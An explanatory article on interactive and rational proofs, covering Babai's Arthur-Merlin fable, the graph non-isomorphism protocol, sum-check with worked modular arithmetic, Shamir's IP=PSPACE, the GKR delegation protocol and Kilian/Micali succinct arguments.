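# Interactive proofs and rational proofs: how a weak verifier can check a more powerful prover

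## What does it mean to check someone more capable than yourself?

Interactive proofs and rational proofs are two methods from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and communication a problem requires. In both, a powerful but untrusted *prover* makes a claim and answers questions about it from a more limited *verifier*. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions and accepts the claim only if the answers pass its tests. In a rational proof, the verifier pays the prover under a rule that makes the truth the most profitable answer on average.

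Interactive proofs and rational proofs both address the problem of delegation. A verifier delegates a computation to a more powerful prover because it can't do the computation itself, so it has to decide whether to act on the prover's answer without recomputing it.

László Babai, one of the founders of the subject, illustrated the problem with a fable in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990). King Arthur, reasonable but impatient, orders the magician Merlin to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple is willing. Merlin is infinitely intelligent and sees at once that no such arrangement exists. As evidence, he writes out all 150! possible pairings (a number with 263 digits) and marks an unwilling couple in each. Arthur cannot read them all in the lifetime of the universe, and he suspects that Merlin skipped a case. Merlin then learns of a theorem by the mathematician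 Dénes Kőnig and returns with a much shorter proof, a set of 79 knights who between them care for only 78 ladies. Arthur quickly checks it and accepts that the marriages are impossible.

Next, Arthur wants the knights seated at the Round Table so that no neighbours fight. Again there is no solution, but this time Merlin has no short obstacle that would prove it, so he goes to prison even though he is right.

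### Written proofs and where they run out

A solved Sudoku is the same kind of evidence that satisfied Arthur. Finding the solution may take an hour, but checking it only requires confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

Complexity theorists study how the work of solving or checking a puzzle grows with the puzzle's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof took to find. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) described NP in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* as a very short conversation in which a prover with exponential time writes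 down one string and a polynomial-time verifier checks it.

Delegation by written proof already happens. OpenAI gave an unreleased AI model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A reader can check those results, like a solved Sudoku, without being able to produce them. The others need human readers, and within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen more. Even a Lean check covers only the theorem as stated, not whether it is new or important.

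Merlin can prove that a seating plan exists by writing it down, but to prove a "no" answer he may have to rule out every possible plan. Nobody knows a form of written proof that stays short in every such case, and most complexity theorists conjecture that there isn't one.

### Questions that the prover cannot foresee

Goldwasser and her co-authors distinguished proofs that can be "written down in a book" from proofs that can be "explained in class". A book's writer has to anticipate every question, while a lecturer only has to answer the ones the class asks. Babai independently devised a similar system the same year, with Merlin as the prover and Arthur as the verifier.

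Interaction alone does not let a verifier check more than a written proof would. If the verifier follows fixed rules, the prover can work out every question beforehand and hand over the whole conversation as a written proof. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson observed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991) that interactive proofs with a verifier that tosses no coins cover exactly NP. Interactive proofs are also limited to NP if the verifier must never accept a false claim. Checking claims beyond NP therefore comes with a small chance of accepting a false one, and there is no known way to avoid this.

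Repeating a random test can make that chance of error tiny. Babai and Moran (1988), in their exposition of Babai's system, give the example of a 300-digit number and a random test that exposes a non-prime more than half the time. A non-prime has less than a 2<sup>-1000</sup> chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. If the number passes them all, Babai and Moran consider it much safer to call it prime than to vouch for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof then ran to over 5,000 pages scattered through the literature. They add that the verifier must toss the coins.

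### Two graphs and a secret coin

Goldreich and his co-authors supplied the standard example. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renaming. To show that two graphs are not isomorphic, it would have to rule out all *n*! renamings of *n* points, and no general short written proof is known.

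Suppose the prover claims that graphs G<sub>0</sub> and G<sub>1</sub> are not isomorphic. Each round of the protocol then runs as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks G<sub>0</sub> or G<sub>1</sub> accordingly.
2. It renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph from which it thinks H came.
4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin and rejects at the first mismatch.

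In a small example, G<sub>0</sub> is a hexagon on the points 1 to 6, and G<sub>1</sub> is a pair of separate triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. Each has six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, so these counts do not distinguish them. The verifier flips a coin that selects G<sub>1</sub>, randomly renames the points, and sends the lines 4-6, 1-6, 1-4, 2-5, 2-3 and 3-5. The prover finds that 1, 4 and 6 form one triangle and 2, 3 and 5 form another, so it answers "G<sub>1</sub>". The prover can always answer correctly because none of the 60 distinct hexagons on six named points is the same as any of the 10 distinct pairs of triangles.

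Now suppose that the prover is lying and both graphs are hexagons, with the points merely in a different order. Whichever way the coin falls, the verifier sends one of the same 60 hexagons, each with equal probability. The general argument is just as short. If G<sub>1</sub> = σ(G<sub>0</sub>) for some renaming σ, the verifier sends either π(G<sub>0</sub>) or π(σ(G<sub>0</sub>)), where π is a random renaming. A random renaming applied after a fixed one is still a uniformly random renaming, so H has the same distribution in both cases:

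Pr[coin = 1 | H] = 1/2.

A lying prover passes one round with probability at most one half, and all *m* rounds with probability at most 2<sup>-m</sup>. That is one chance in 1,048,576 for twenty rounds and about one in a trillion for forty. Unlimited computing power doesn't improve these odds, because H contains no information about the coin.

The verifier can ask questions that it could not answer itself and still check the prover's answers, because it chooses each answer first and then builds the question from it. It knows where H came from because it made H. The prover can work out the answer from H only if the claim is true.

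Goldwasser and her co-authors had already used this trick on numbers in 1985. Modulo 7, the squares of the numbers from 1 to 6 leave the remainders 1, 2 and 4, so 3 is not a square. To test that claim, the verifier secretly picks a number *r* and sends either *r*² or 3*r*². If *r* = 2, the prover receives 4 or 5, and it can tell that 4 is a square and 5 is not. If the prover had falsely claimed that 2 is not a square, the verifier would have sent *r*² or 2*r*². Both are random squares, so the prover could only have guessed which one it had received. When the modulus is hundreds of digits long and its factorisation is unknown, nobody knows a fast way for the verifier to tell squares from non-squares alone. The later journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), credits the graph protocol to Goldreich and his co-authors, who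 built on these ideas.

The honest prover in the graph protocol does not need unlimited computing power. According to Goldreich and colleagues, a polynomial-time machine is enough if it has an *oracle* for graph isomorphism. An oracle is a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. In other settings, it can be a human judge or a database. Here the prover asks the oracle whether H is isomorphic to G<sub>1</sub> and passes on the answer.

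Graph isomorphism is a weaker example of a task beyond the verifier than it was in 1991, when the best general algorithm took time exponential in roughly the square root of *n*. Babai's algorithm of 2016 cut this to quasipolynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than every polynomial. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) claim a further improvement, to the bound in the title of their preprint, *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*. No polynomial-time algorithm for all graphs is known. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) points out that software such as Nauty has long made the problem easy in practice. The protocol is valuable for its proof of soundness, which would hold even if the problem were extremely hard.

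### The definitions

An *interactive proof* is a protocol between a polynomial-time verifier V and a prover P that satisfies two conditions. In the version with constant error they read:

- *Completeness:* if the claim is true, V accepts with probability at least 2/3 when P follows the protocol.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, V accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever prover takes the place of P.

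The graph protocol improves on both bounds, since an honest prover never fails and the error on false claims is 2<sup>-m</sup>. The constants 2/3 and 1/3 matter little because the verifier can repeat a protocol with fresh coin flips and take the majority outcome. With these constants, 250 repetitions push the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a million.

The probability in the soundness condition is only over coin tosses. The bound holds for each false claim separately and does not depend on how often provers lie, so it is not the probability that an accepted claim is false. If a prover submits a million false claims at twenty rounds each, the verifier should expect to accept about one.

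The conditions require that a prover with a true claim be able to convince the verifier, but they don't require it to try. A rejection may therefore mean that the claim is false, or that the prover was incompetent or unwilling.

An *argument* has the same form as an interactive proof, but its soundness holds only against provers too weak to break a stated cryptographic assumption, such as that nobody can factor large numbers in feasible time. In an interactive proof, no amount of computing power raises a cheating prover's chance of success above the stated bound, so the distinction matters more as the prover gets stronger.

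Protocols also differ in whether the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. The graph protocol fails if the prover sees the toss, but in Babai's games Arthur shows Merlin every toss. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that the two kinds of protocol can establish the same claims, with at most two extra messages. For graphs, Arthur can replace the secret toss with a test of the size of a set. The set pairs each renamed version of either graph with each renaming that leaves that version unchanged. It has 720 pairs if both graphs are hexagons, and 1,440 if one is a hexagon and the other consists of two triangles. Merlin can convince Arthur that the set has the larger size by answering public random challenges.

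Complexity theorists use classes larger than NP to describe which problems such protocols can check. #P (read "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, such as how many ways there are to complete a Sudoku grid. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. NEXP is the version of NP in which proofs can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time. Interactive proofs with one prover can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so the gap in power between prover and verifier is a conjecture, though hardly anybody in the field doubts it.

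### What the definitions leave out and what they need

The verifier needs only "to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses", as Goldwasser and colleagues put it. It does not have to trust the prover or know anything about the prover's workings or motives, and the definitions set no limit on the prover's power.

They do need the following, mostly without saying so:

- **An exact statement.** Both parties hold the same input, and a mathematical definition settles whether the claim about it is true. The *specification* is the exact statement that a protocol checks, as opposed to what the verifier's owner wants.
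- **Randomness that the prover cannot predict.** The coins must stay private in the graph protocol; in a public-coin protocol they must be fresh when the verifier reveals them. Babai and Moran mention that one can question whether truly independent random choices exist, and set the matter aside. They also note that outsiders have no reason to accept the outcome unless they trust whoever tossed the coins.
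- **A verifier that runs as written.** It carries out each step of its program, and the prover can influence it only through the messages that the protocol allows.

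## How can a few random questions check an enormous calculation?

In Babai's fable, Merlin knows that the knights cannot be seated peacefully, but he is in prison because he has no short proof. An e-mail of 13 December 1989 frees him. In that e-mail, which was real, Lance Fortnow announced a protocol that he had devised with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the exact number of solutions to a problem, so Merlin can use it to prove that the number of peaceful seatings is zero.

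In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) used the *permanent*, a number computed from a square table of numbers. If the table has a 1 for each willing couple and a 0 for each unwilling one, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off in willing couples. They credit Babai and Fortnow, and also Adi Shamir, with a version that counts the solutions of a logical formula. That version is easier to follow, and its core is now called the *sum-check protocol*.

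Counting the solutions directly means adding one number for every way of setting the formula's variables, which is impractical for more than a few dozen variables. In sum-check, the prover states the total. In each round, the verifier replaces the current claim with a claim about a randomly chosen smaller sum that has one fewer variable. After the last round, only one number is left, and the verifier can calculate it without help.

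### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The formula "(x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>) or x<sub>3</sub>" has three variables, each either true (1) or false (0), so there are eight possible settings. The formula is true in the four settings with x<sub>3</sub> = 1 and in one more, x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> = 1 with x<sub>3</sub> = 0, so the correct count is 5.

Both parties first translate the logic into arithmetic that gives the same results on 0 and 1:

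- "not a" becomes 1 − a
- "a and b" becomes ab
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab

The formula turns into the polynomial

g(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>,

and the number of solutions is the sum of g over the eight settings. Unlike the formula, g also has a value at points such as (7, 20, 50), which correspond to no setting of the variables. The verifier will do its checking at points like these.

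The prover and verifier do all arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The numbers 0 to 100 with this arithmetic form a *finite field*, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The prime must exceed the largest possible count, which is 8 here. The verifier rejects any claimed count outside 0 to 8, because a false claim of 106 would otherwise be treated as 5, which has the same remainder.

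### A run with an honest prover

1. The prover claims that the count is 5. It leaves x<sub>1</sub> open, writing X for it, and adds up g over the four settings of x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>. The four terms are 0, 1, X and 1, so it sends X + 2.
2. The verifier adds the values of this message at X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 2 + 3 = 5, as claimed. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, gets 7, and sends it to the prover. Since 7 + 2 = 9, the prover now has to show that g(7, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) adds up to 9 over the remaining four settings.
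3. The prover leaves x<sub>2</sub> open and sends 7Y + 1. The verifier checks that 1 + 8 = 9 and draws 20. The message has the value 141 there, which is 40 modulo 101.
4. The prover leaves x<sub>3</sub> open and sends 39 − 38Z. The verifier checks that 39 + 1 = 40 and draws 50. The message has the value −1861 there, which is 58 modulo 101.
5. The verifier works out g(7, 20, 50) for itself. It gets 140 + 50 − 7000 = −6810, which is also 58 modulo 101, and accepts.

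The verifier also rejects any message whose degree (the highest power of its open variable) is above the allowed limit, which is 1 here. Without this test, a prover could support the false total 6 by sending a polynomial of degree 100 that agrees with X + 2 at every number from 1 to 100 and is wrong only at 0. The prover would then get past the random draw 100 times out of 101.

With eight settings, the protocol saves the verifier no work. But a formula with 300 variables that occur 10,000 times in all has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> settings, far more than anyone could examine. The protocol then takes 300 rounds, in which the prover sends at most 10,300 numbers. With a prime just above 2<sup>300</sup>, these numbers take up less than 400 kilobytes.

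### A prover that claims 6

A prover that claims 6 cannot open with X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5. It needs a different polynomial, and a good way to find one is to run the protocol for the wrong formula. The formula "x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>" has six solutions and differs from the original in only one of the eight settings, x<sub>1</sub> = 1 with x<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>3</sub> = 0. With the same random draws, the run goes like this:

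| Round | True polynomial | False message | Sum of false message at 0 and 1 | Random draw | True value there | False value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 2 | 2X + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 7Y + 1 | 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 − 38Z | 7 − 6Z | 7 + 1 = 8 | 50 | 58 | 10 |

The prover passes every sum test because its claims are consistent with each other. But its last claim is that g(7, 20, 50) is 10, and the verifier can calculate that it is 58. The verifier therefore rejects, without finding out which of the eight settings the prover got wrong.

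This prover would have escaped detection if the first draw had been 0, the second 1 or the third 1. The false message equals the true polynomial at each of those numbers, so the prover would have started the next round with a true claim, which it could defend honestly. The chance that at least one of the three draws lets the prover escape is 1 − (100/101)<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.94%.

The verifier must draw each number only after the prover has sent its polynomial, because a prover that guesses the number in advance can choose a false polynomial that matches the true one there. If the prover had guessed that the first draw would be 7, it could have sent 32X + 88. That polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 208, which is 6 modulo 101, and its value at 7 is 9, the same as the true polynomial's. The verifier would have accepted 6 as the count. The draws don't need to stay secret afterwards,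 since the verifier sends them to the prover.

### How likely a lie is to survive

Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most *d*, have the same value at no more than *d* points. This is because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d*. Each point *a* where the difference equals zero contributes a factor (X − *a*), and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *d* can have at most *d* such factors. The argument depends on the modulus being prime. Modulo 100, for example, the polynomial 10X has degree 1 but is zero at ten different numbers.

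Now suppose that the prover begins a round with a false claim. If it sends the true polynomial, the values at 0 and 1 do not add up to the claim, and the verifier rejects at once. If it sends a different polynomial, the two agree on at most *d* of the *p* numbers in the field. With probability at least 1 − *d*/*p*, the random draw therefore leaves the prover with another false claim. After the last round, the verifier's own calculation exposes any claim that is still false. To get a false count accepted, the prover has to be lucky in at least one of the *n* rounds, so

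Pr[the verifier accepts a false count] ≤ *nd*/*p*.

In the example, this bound is 3 × 1/101, or about 2.97%. The prover that used "x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>3</sub>" had a 2.94% chance of success, and no prover can do better, because none can have more than one chance in 101 in any single round. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the prover already knows both polynomials completely and lacks only the verifier's next draw.

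A 3% chance of error would be too high for most purposes, but the verifier can reduce it by choosing a larger prime. With a prime near 2<sup>128</sup>, the chance of error in the same three-variable example falls below 10<sup>−38</sup>. Each extra binary digit in the prime halves the chance of error and makes every number exchanged just one binary digit longer. For the formula with 300 variables, the prime has to exceed 2<sup>300</sup> anyway, because the count can be that large. The degrees of the formula's variables add up to at most 10,000, so the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 10<sup>−86</sup>.

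The same fact holds for polynomials in several variables, where it is known as the *Schwartz-Zippel lemma*. If a polynomial has total degree *d* (the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms) and isn't zero everywhere, then it is zero at no more than a fraction *d*/*p* of all points. The true and false formulas in the example show what this achieves. Their polynomials differ by

x<sub>1</sub>(1 − x<sub>2</sub>)(1 − x<sub>3</sub>).

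The two polynomials agree on seven of the eight settings of 0s and 1s, but on only 30,301 of all 1,030,301 points over the field (less than 3%). An error in a single setting therefore changes the polynomial's value at almost every point, even though a spot check of one random setting would miss it seven times out of eight. With 300 variables, a spot check of a million settings would have practically no chance of finding the error, but evaluating the polynomial at one random point would almost certainly reveal it.

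### Merlin's proof for the permanent

The original protocol for the permanent uses the same fact about polynomials to merge claims. The permanent of a table with *N* rows and columns is a weighted sum of the permanents of *N* smaller tables, each omitting the first row and one column. The prover states these smaller permanents. If the original claim was false, at least one of the new ones must be false too, but the verifier doesn't know which.

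Lund and colleagues therefore merge the claims two at a time. Given two tables C and D, the verifier considers the table C + *x*(D − C), which equals C when *x* = 0 and D when *x* = 1. Its permanent is a polynomial in *x* whose degree is at most the number of rows. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 match the two claims. The verifier then picks a random *x* and keeps only the claim about the permanent of the table at that *x*. If either original claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false. After enough merging and shrinking, only a table with a single entry remains, and the verifier reads off its permanent.

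The total probability of error is below *N*<sup>3</sup>/*p*, where *p* is a prime between *N*! and 2*N*!. For a table of 150 knights and 150 ladies, that is less than one in 10<sup>250</sup>. To prove that no peaceful seating exists, Merlin needs a much larger table, which in the fable has 103,680,300 rows. Its permanent is a known multiple of the number of peaceful seatings, and Merlin offers to convince Arthur that the permanent is zero.

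This result surprised the field because, as Lund and colleagues recall, theorists had generally believed that interactive proofs could handle little beyond NP, and in particular could not prove "no" answers such as Merlin's. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had even given formal evidence for that belief with a result about parties who have access to an oracle. The polynomial method does not contradict their result because the method fails when the parties have such access.

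Checking a permanent also seems to require more rounds as the table grows. The first version took about *N*<sup>2</sup> rounds, and Babai suggested a way to merge all *N* claims at once that cuts this to about *N*. Lund and colleagues point out that a protocol with a fixed number of rounds for every table size would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, an infinite series of ever larger classes built on top of NP, into a few levels. Most complexity theorists think the levels are all different, so they don't expect such a protocol to exist.

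### From counting to perfect play

On 26 December 1989, within two weeks of Fortnow's e-mail, Shamir sent one with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. He presented the theorem at a conference in 1990 and published the journal version, *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992), two years later.

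An interactive proof for one problem is enough to cover all of PSPACE if every other PSPACE problem can be translated into that one. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer identified such a problem in 1973. The problem is to decide whether a statement of this form is true: "there is an x<sub>1</sub> such that for every x<sub>2</sub> there is an x<sub>3</sub>, and so on, that makes this formula true". Lyuu (2007) treats the statement as a game in which two players take turns setting the variables, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. The statement is true exactly when the player trying to make the formula true can always win.

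Many board games fit this pattern. In Hex, players take turns filling cells, so a game on an *n*-by-*n* board lasts at most *n*<sup>2</sup> moves. The obvious written proof that a player can force a win would be exponentially long, because it would list a reply to every line of play by the opponent. Shamir's theorem shows that a verifier can check the claim in polynomial time, even if it cannot play the game well.

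The translation into arithmetic needs two more rules. "There is an x" becomes the sum of the values for x = 0 and x = 1, as before, and "for every x" becomes their product. The statement is true exactly when the result is positive. For example, it is true that for every x<sub>3</sub>, some x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> make "(x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>) or x<sub>3</sub>" true. The sum over x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> is 1 when x<sub>3</sub> = 0 and 4 when x<sub>3</sub> = 1, and the product of 1 and 4 is positive. The protocol then runs like sum-check, except that in each "for every" round the verifier multiplies the two values instead of adding them.

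Products cause a problem because multiplying two polynomials can double the degree, while adding them never raises it. Putting "for every y" in front of the formula "x" turns it into x · x = x<sup>2</sup>, and a second such phrase turns it into x<sup>4</sup>. Forty such phrases give a degree of more than a trillion. The prover's message would then generally be too long for the verifier to read, and the bound on the error, which grows with the degree, would be worthless.

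Shamir's remedy was to rename the variables. After each "for every", he inserts fresh copies of all earlier variables and a clause that forces each copy to equal its original. The rest of the formula uses only the copies, so each variable passes through at most a couple of products. SLMath's *Worksheet 3* (2023) calls a formula "simple" if at most one "for every" comes between a variable's introduction and any later use of it. According to Babai, renaming at most squares the length of the formula, and the degrees stay roughly proportional to its original length.

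A later method by Alexander Shen lowers the degree directly. Only the values at 0 and 1 have to be right, and there x<sup>2</sup> is the same as x. Shen replaces a polynomial p(x) by the straight line through its values at those two points:

(1 − x)p(0) + x p(1).

Each replacement needs an extra round, since the verifier must connect a claim about the line to one about the original polynomial. Suppose the prover has claimed that the line equals *v* at x = 7. The prover sends p, which now has a low degree, and the verifier checks that −6p(0) + 7p(1) = *v*. The verifier then picks a new random number and continues with the claim about p at that number. As before, a false claim becomes a true one only if that number is one of the few points where two different polynomials agree. With up to *n* replacements after each of *n* quantifiers (the phrases "there is" and "for every"), the protocol takes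 about *n*<sup>2</sup> rounds.

The values can also become enormous, up to about 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> for a formula of length *n*, so the prover and verifier work modulo a prime below 2<sup>n</sup>. If the statement is true, the prover can name a prime for which the result is not zero, because a positive number of that size cannot be a multiple of every prime below 2<sup>n</sup>. If the statement is false, the result is zero for every prime, so choosing the prime gives the prover no advantage.

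### Why one prover can reach no further

Any problem with an interactive proof is also in PSPACE. Babai traces this half of the theorem to earlier work by Christos Papadimitriou. One can treat the conversation as a game and draw it as a tree, in which every path from the root is a possible exchange of messages. At the end of each path, the verifier accepts (1) or rejects (0). Working back from the ends, one takes the average wherever the verifier tosses coins and the maximum wherever the prover chooses a reply. The number at the root is the best chance any prover has of being accepted, which by the definition of an interactive proof is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false.

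The tree is exponentially large, but a computer can explore it one path at a time, reusing the same memory. It only has to store its position and the partial results along the current path. This takes a polynomial amount of memory, although the search may take exponential time.

This ceiling applies however powerful the prover is. Even a prover that could solve problems far beyond PSPACE would have no general way to convince a polynomial-time verifier of its answers, unless the verifier could also question a second prover separately.

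### What the honest prover has to spend

Shamir's theorem limits the verifier's work but doesn't guarantee that the honest prover can finish in a reasonable time. In the counting protocol, the prover must sum a polynomial over an exponential number of settings. For a formula with 60 variables, that is about 10<sup>18</sup> settings, which would take a machine that handles a billion per second more than 36 years. With 300 variables, the sum is infeasible. The verifier would still be protected from false counts, but nobody could prove the correct count to it.

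Most of the prover's work is the counting itself. Each round fixes one more variable, which halves the number of terms the prover has to add up. If the polynomial has low degree in every variable, all the rounds together take only a few times as much work as the count alone, so proving the answer is not much harder than finding it by brute force. For some formulas, a shortcut gives the count faster, but it may not produce the intermediate polynomials that the prover must send to the verifier.

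For the permanent, the prover's messages consist of permanents, or of polynomials that the prover can reconstruct from a few permanents. Lund and colleagues used this to check software. Suppose somebody supplies a program that is meant to compute permanents. The user can play the verifier and use the program as the prover. If the program passes, its answer is almost certainly correct, and if it fails, it must have computed some permanent wrongly. The user doesn't need a second program or any knowledge of how the first one works.

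Babai also describes how to repair a program that is right on nearly all tables but wrong on a few. To find the permanent of a table A with *n* rows, the user picks a random table B and runs the program on A + B, A + 2B and so on up to A + (*n* + 1)B. Each of these tables is random on its own, so the program is probably right on all of them, even if it always fails on A. The permanent of A + *z*B is a polynomial in *z* of degree at most *n*, so the *n* + 1 answers determine it. Its value at *z* = 0 is the permanent of A.

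These methods still require a program that can compute permanents, and nobody knows a fast one for large tables. Sum-check has become much more useful for checking calculations that a machine can carry out, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) treats it as one of the essential tools.

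## What does checking cost when the prover is a real machine?

Sum-check protects the verifier, but its honest prover may have to add up more terms than any computer could handle. Most people who delegate a computation only want a server to do in an hour what would take their laptop a month, and to know that the server did it correctly.

A real machine can serve as the prover in a *doubly efficient* proof, where the honest prover does only a feasible amount of work and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself requires. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum presented a general protocol of this kind in 2008 and published the journal version, *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, in 2015. Muggles are the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels, and the subtitle refers to provers that don't need the unlimited computing power of Merlin,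 the traditional all-powerful prover.

### From the output down to the input

The protocol, known as GKR after its inventors, treats a computation as a circuit made of layers of gates, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Both parties know the input and the wiring. The prover runs the circuit and claims an output. The verifier uses sum-check to turn that claim into one about the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the input.

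A small circuit with inputs 3, 5, 2 and 7 shows the steps. Two gates multiply the inputs in pairs, giving 15 and 14, and a final gate adds the products. The prover claims the output is 29. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

1. The prover sends 15 − X, the line whose values at 0 and 1 are the two products. The verifier checks that 15 + 14 = 29 and draws 7, where the line has the value 8. The prover now has to defend that 8.
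2. A line's value at 7 is −6 times its value at 0 plus 7 times its value at 1, and the line 13X − 6 supplies these two weights. The left-hand factors of the products, 3 and 2, lie on the line 3 − X, and the right-hand factors, 5 and 7, lie on 2X + 5. The prover multiplies the three lines together and sends −26X<sup>3</sup> + 25X<sup>2</sup> + 189X − 90. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 8 (they are −90 and 98). It then draws 20, where the polynomial has the value 14 modulo 101.
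3. The claim now depends on two numbers, the values of the left-hand and right-hand lines at 20. The prover sends 62W − 17, which equals the left-hand value, −17, at W = 0 and the right-hand value, 45, at W = 1. The verifier checks that 254 × (−17) × 45 is 14 modulo 101, where 254 is the weight 13 × 20 − 6. It draws 50 and gets 3083, which is 53 modulo 101.
4. The four inputs define the polynomial 3 − X + 2W + 3XW. The verifier evaluates it at X = 20 and W = 50, also gets 53, and accepts.

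Step 3 merges two claims into one. Without it, the number of claims would double at every layer, and a circuit with 100 layers would leave the verifier with 2<sup>100</sup> claims to check. If the prover had falsely claimed an output of 30, the random draws would almost certainly have led to a false claim about the inputs, given a large enough prime. The verifier has the inputs, so it could check that claim directly.

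### The price of depth

For a circuit with *S* gates, *D* layers and *n* inputs, the verifier's work is roughly *n* + *D*, multiplied by a power of log *S*. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed only that the prover's work is polynomial in *S*. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced it to about *S* log *S* in 2012, and later systems made it proportional to *S*.

For a circuit with 100 layers of 2<sup>24</sup> gates each, or about 1.7 billion gates, the proof has 48 rounds of sum-check per layer, with three numbers per round, plus a merging message of 25 numbers per layer. That makes 16,900 numbers in total. If each number has 128 bits, the proof is about 270 kilobytes and the chance of accepting a false output is below 10<sup>−34</sup>.

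These savings require the circuit's wiring to follow a simple pattern. If it doesn't, the verifier has to read the whole circuit, which takes about as long as running it. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that some one-time preprocessing is unavoidable for general circuits, so the method saves time when one circuit runs on many inputs.

Depth is a harder limit. If every step of a program needs the result of the step before, the circuit has about as many layers as the program has steps, and the verifier saves nothing. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum gave a protocol that avoids this limit, but only for polynomial-time programs that use little memory. The number of rounds is fixed, however long the program runs, and the verifier's work is close to the length of the input.

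### Replacing the conversation with a hash

A GKR proof takes thousands of rounds and convinces only the verifier that chose the random challenges. Cryptography can compress it into one short message that anyone can check.

The idea begins with *probabilistically checkable proofs*. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and several co-authors proved that every claim in NP has a written proof that a verifier can check by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. This proof is only polynomially longer than an ordinary one. The check works because the encoding spreads any error over much of the proof, just as one wrong setting of a formula changes its polynomial almost everywhere.

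The text must be fixed before the verifier chooses where to look. If the prover keeps the text and answers questions about it, it can adapt each answer to the question. Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The prover hashes every block of the text, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, and sends that one to the verifier. For a text of 2<sup>30</sup> blocks, this commitment is 32 bytes long. To reveal one block, the prover sends the block and the 30 fingerprints the verifier needs to recompute the final one, which add 960 bytes. The prover can change a block afterwards only if it finds two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

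Silvio Micali then removed the interaction using a technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had published in 1986. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result in place of the verifier's coins. If the prover changes a message to suit the coins, the coins change too. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) traces today's *SNARGs* (succinct non-interactive arguments) back to Kilian and Micali. A *SNARK* is a SNARG that also guarantees that the prover knows a solution, not just that one exists.

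The Fiat-Shamir step replaces the verifier's random coins with a hash, so a cheating prover can make unlimited attempts in private, discard the failures and publish the first success. In a live protocol, the verifier would catch a failed attempt. With an error of 2<sup>−40</sup>, cheating takes about 2<sup>40</sup> attempts on average, which a machine making a billion per second would finish in about 18 minutes. Designers therefore aim for errors nearer 2<sup>−128</sup>.

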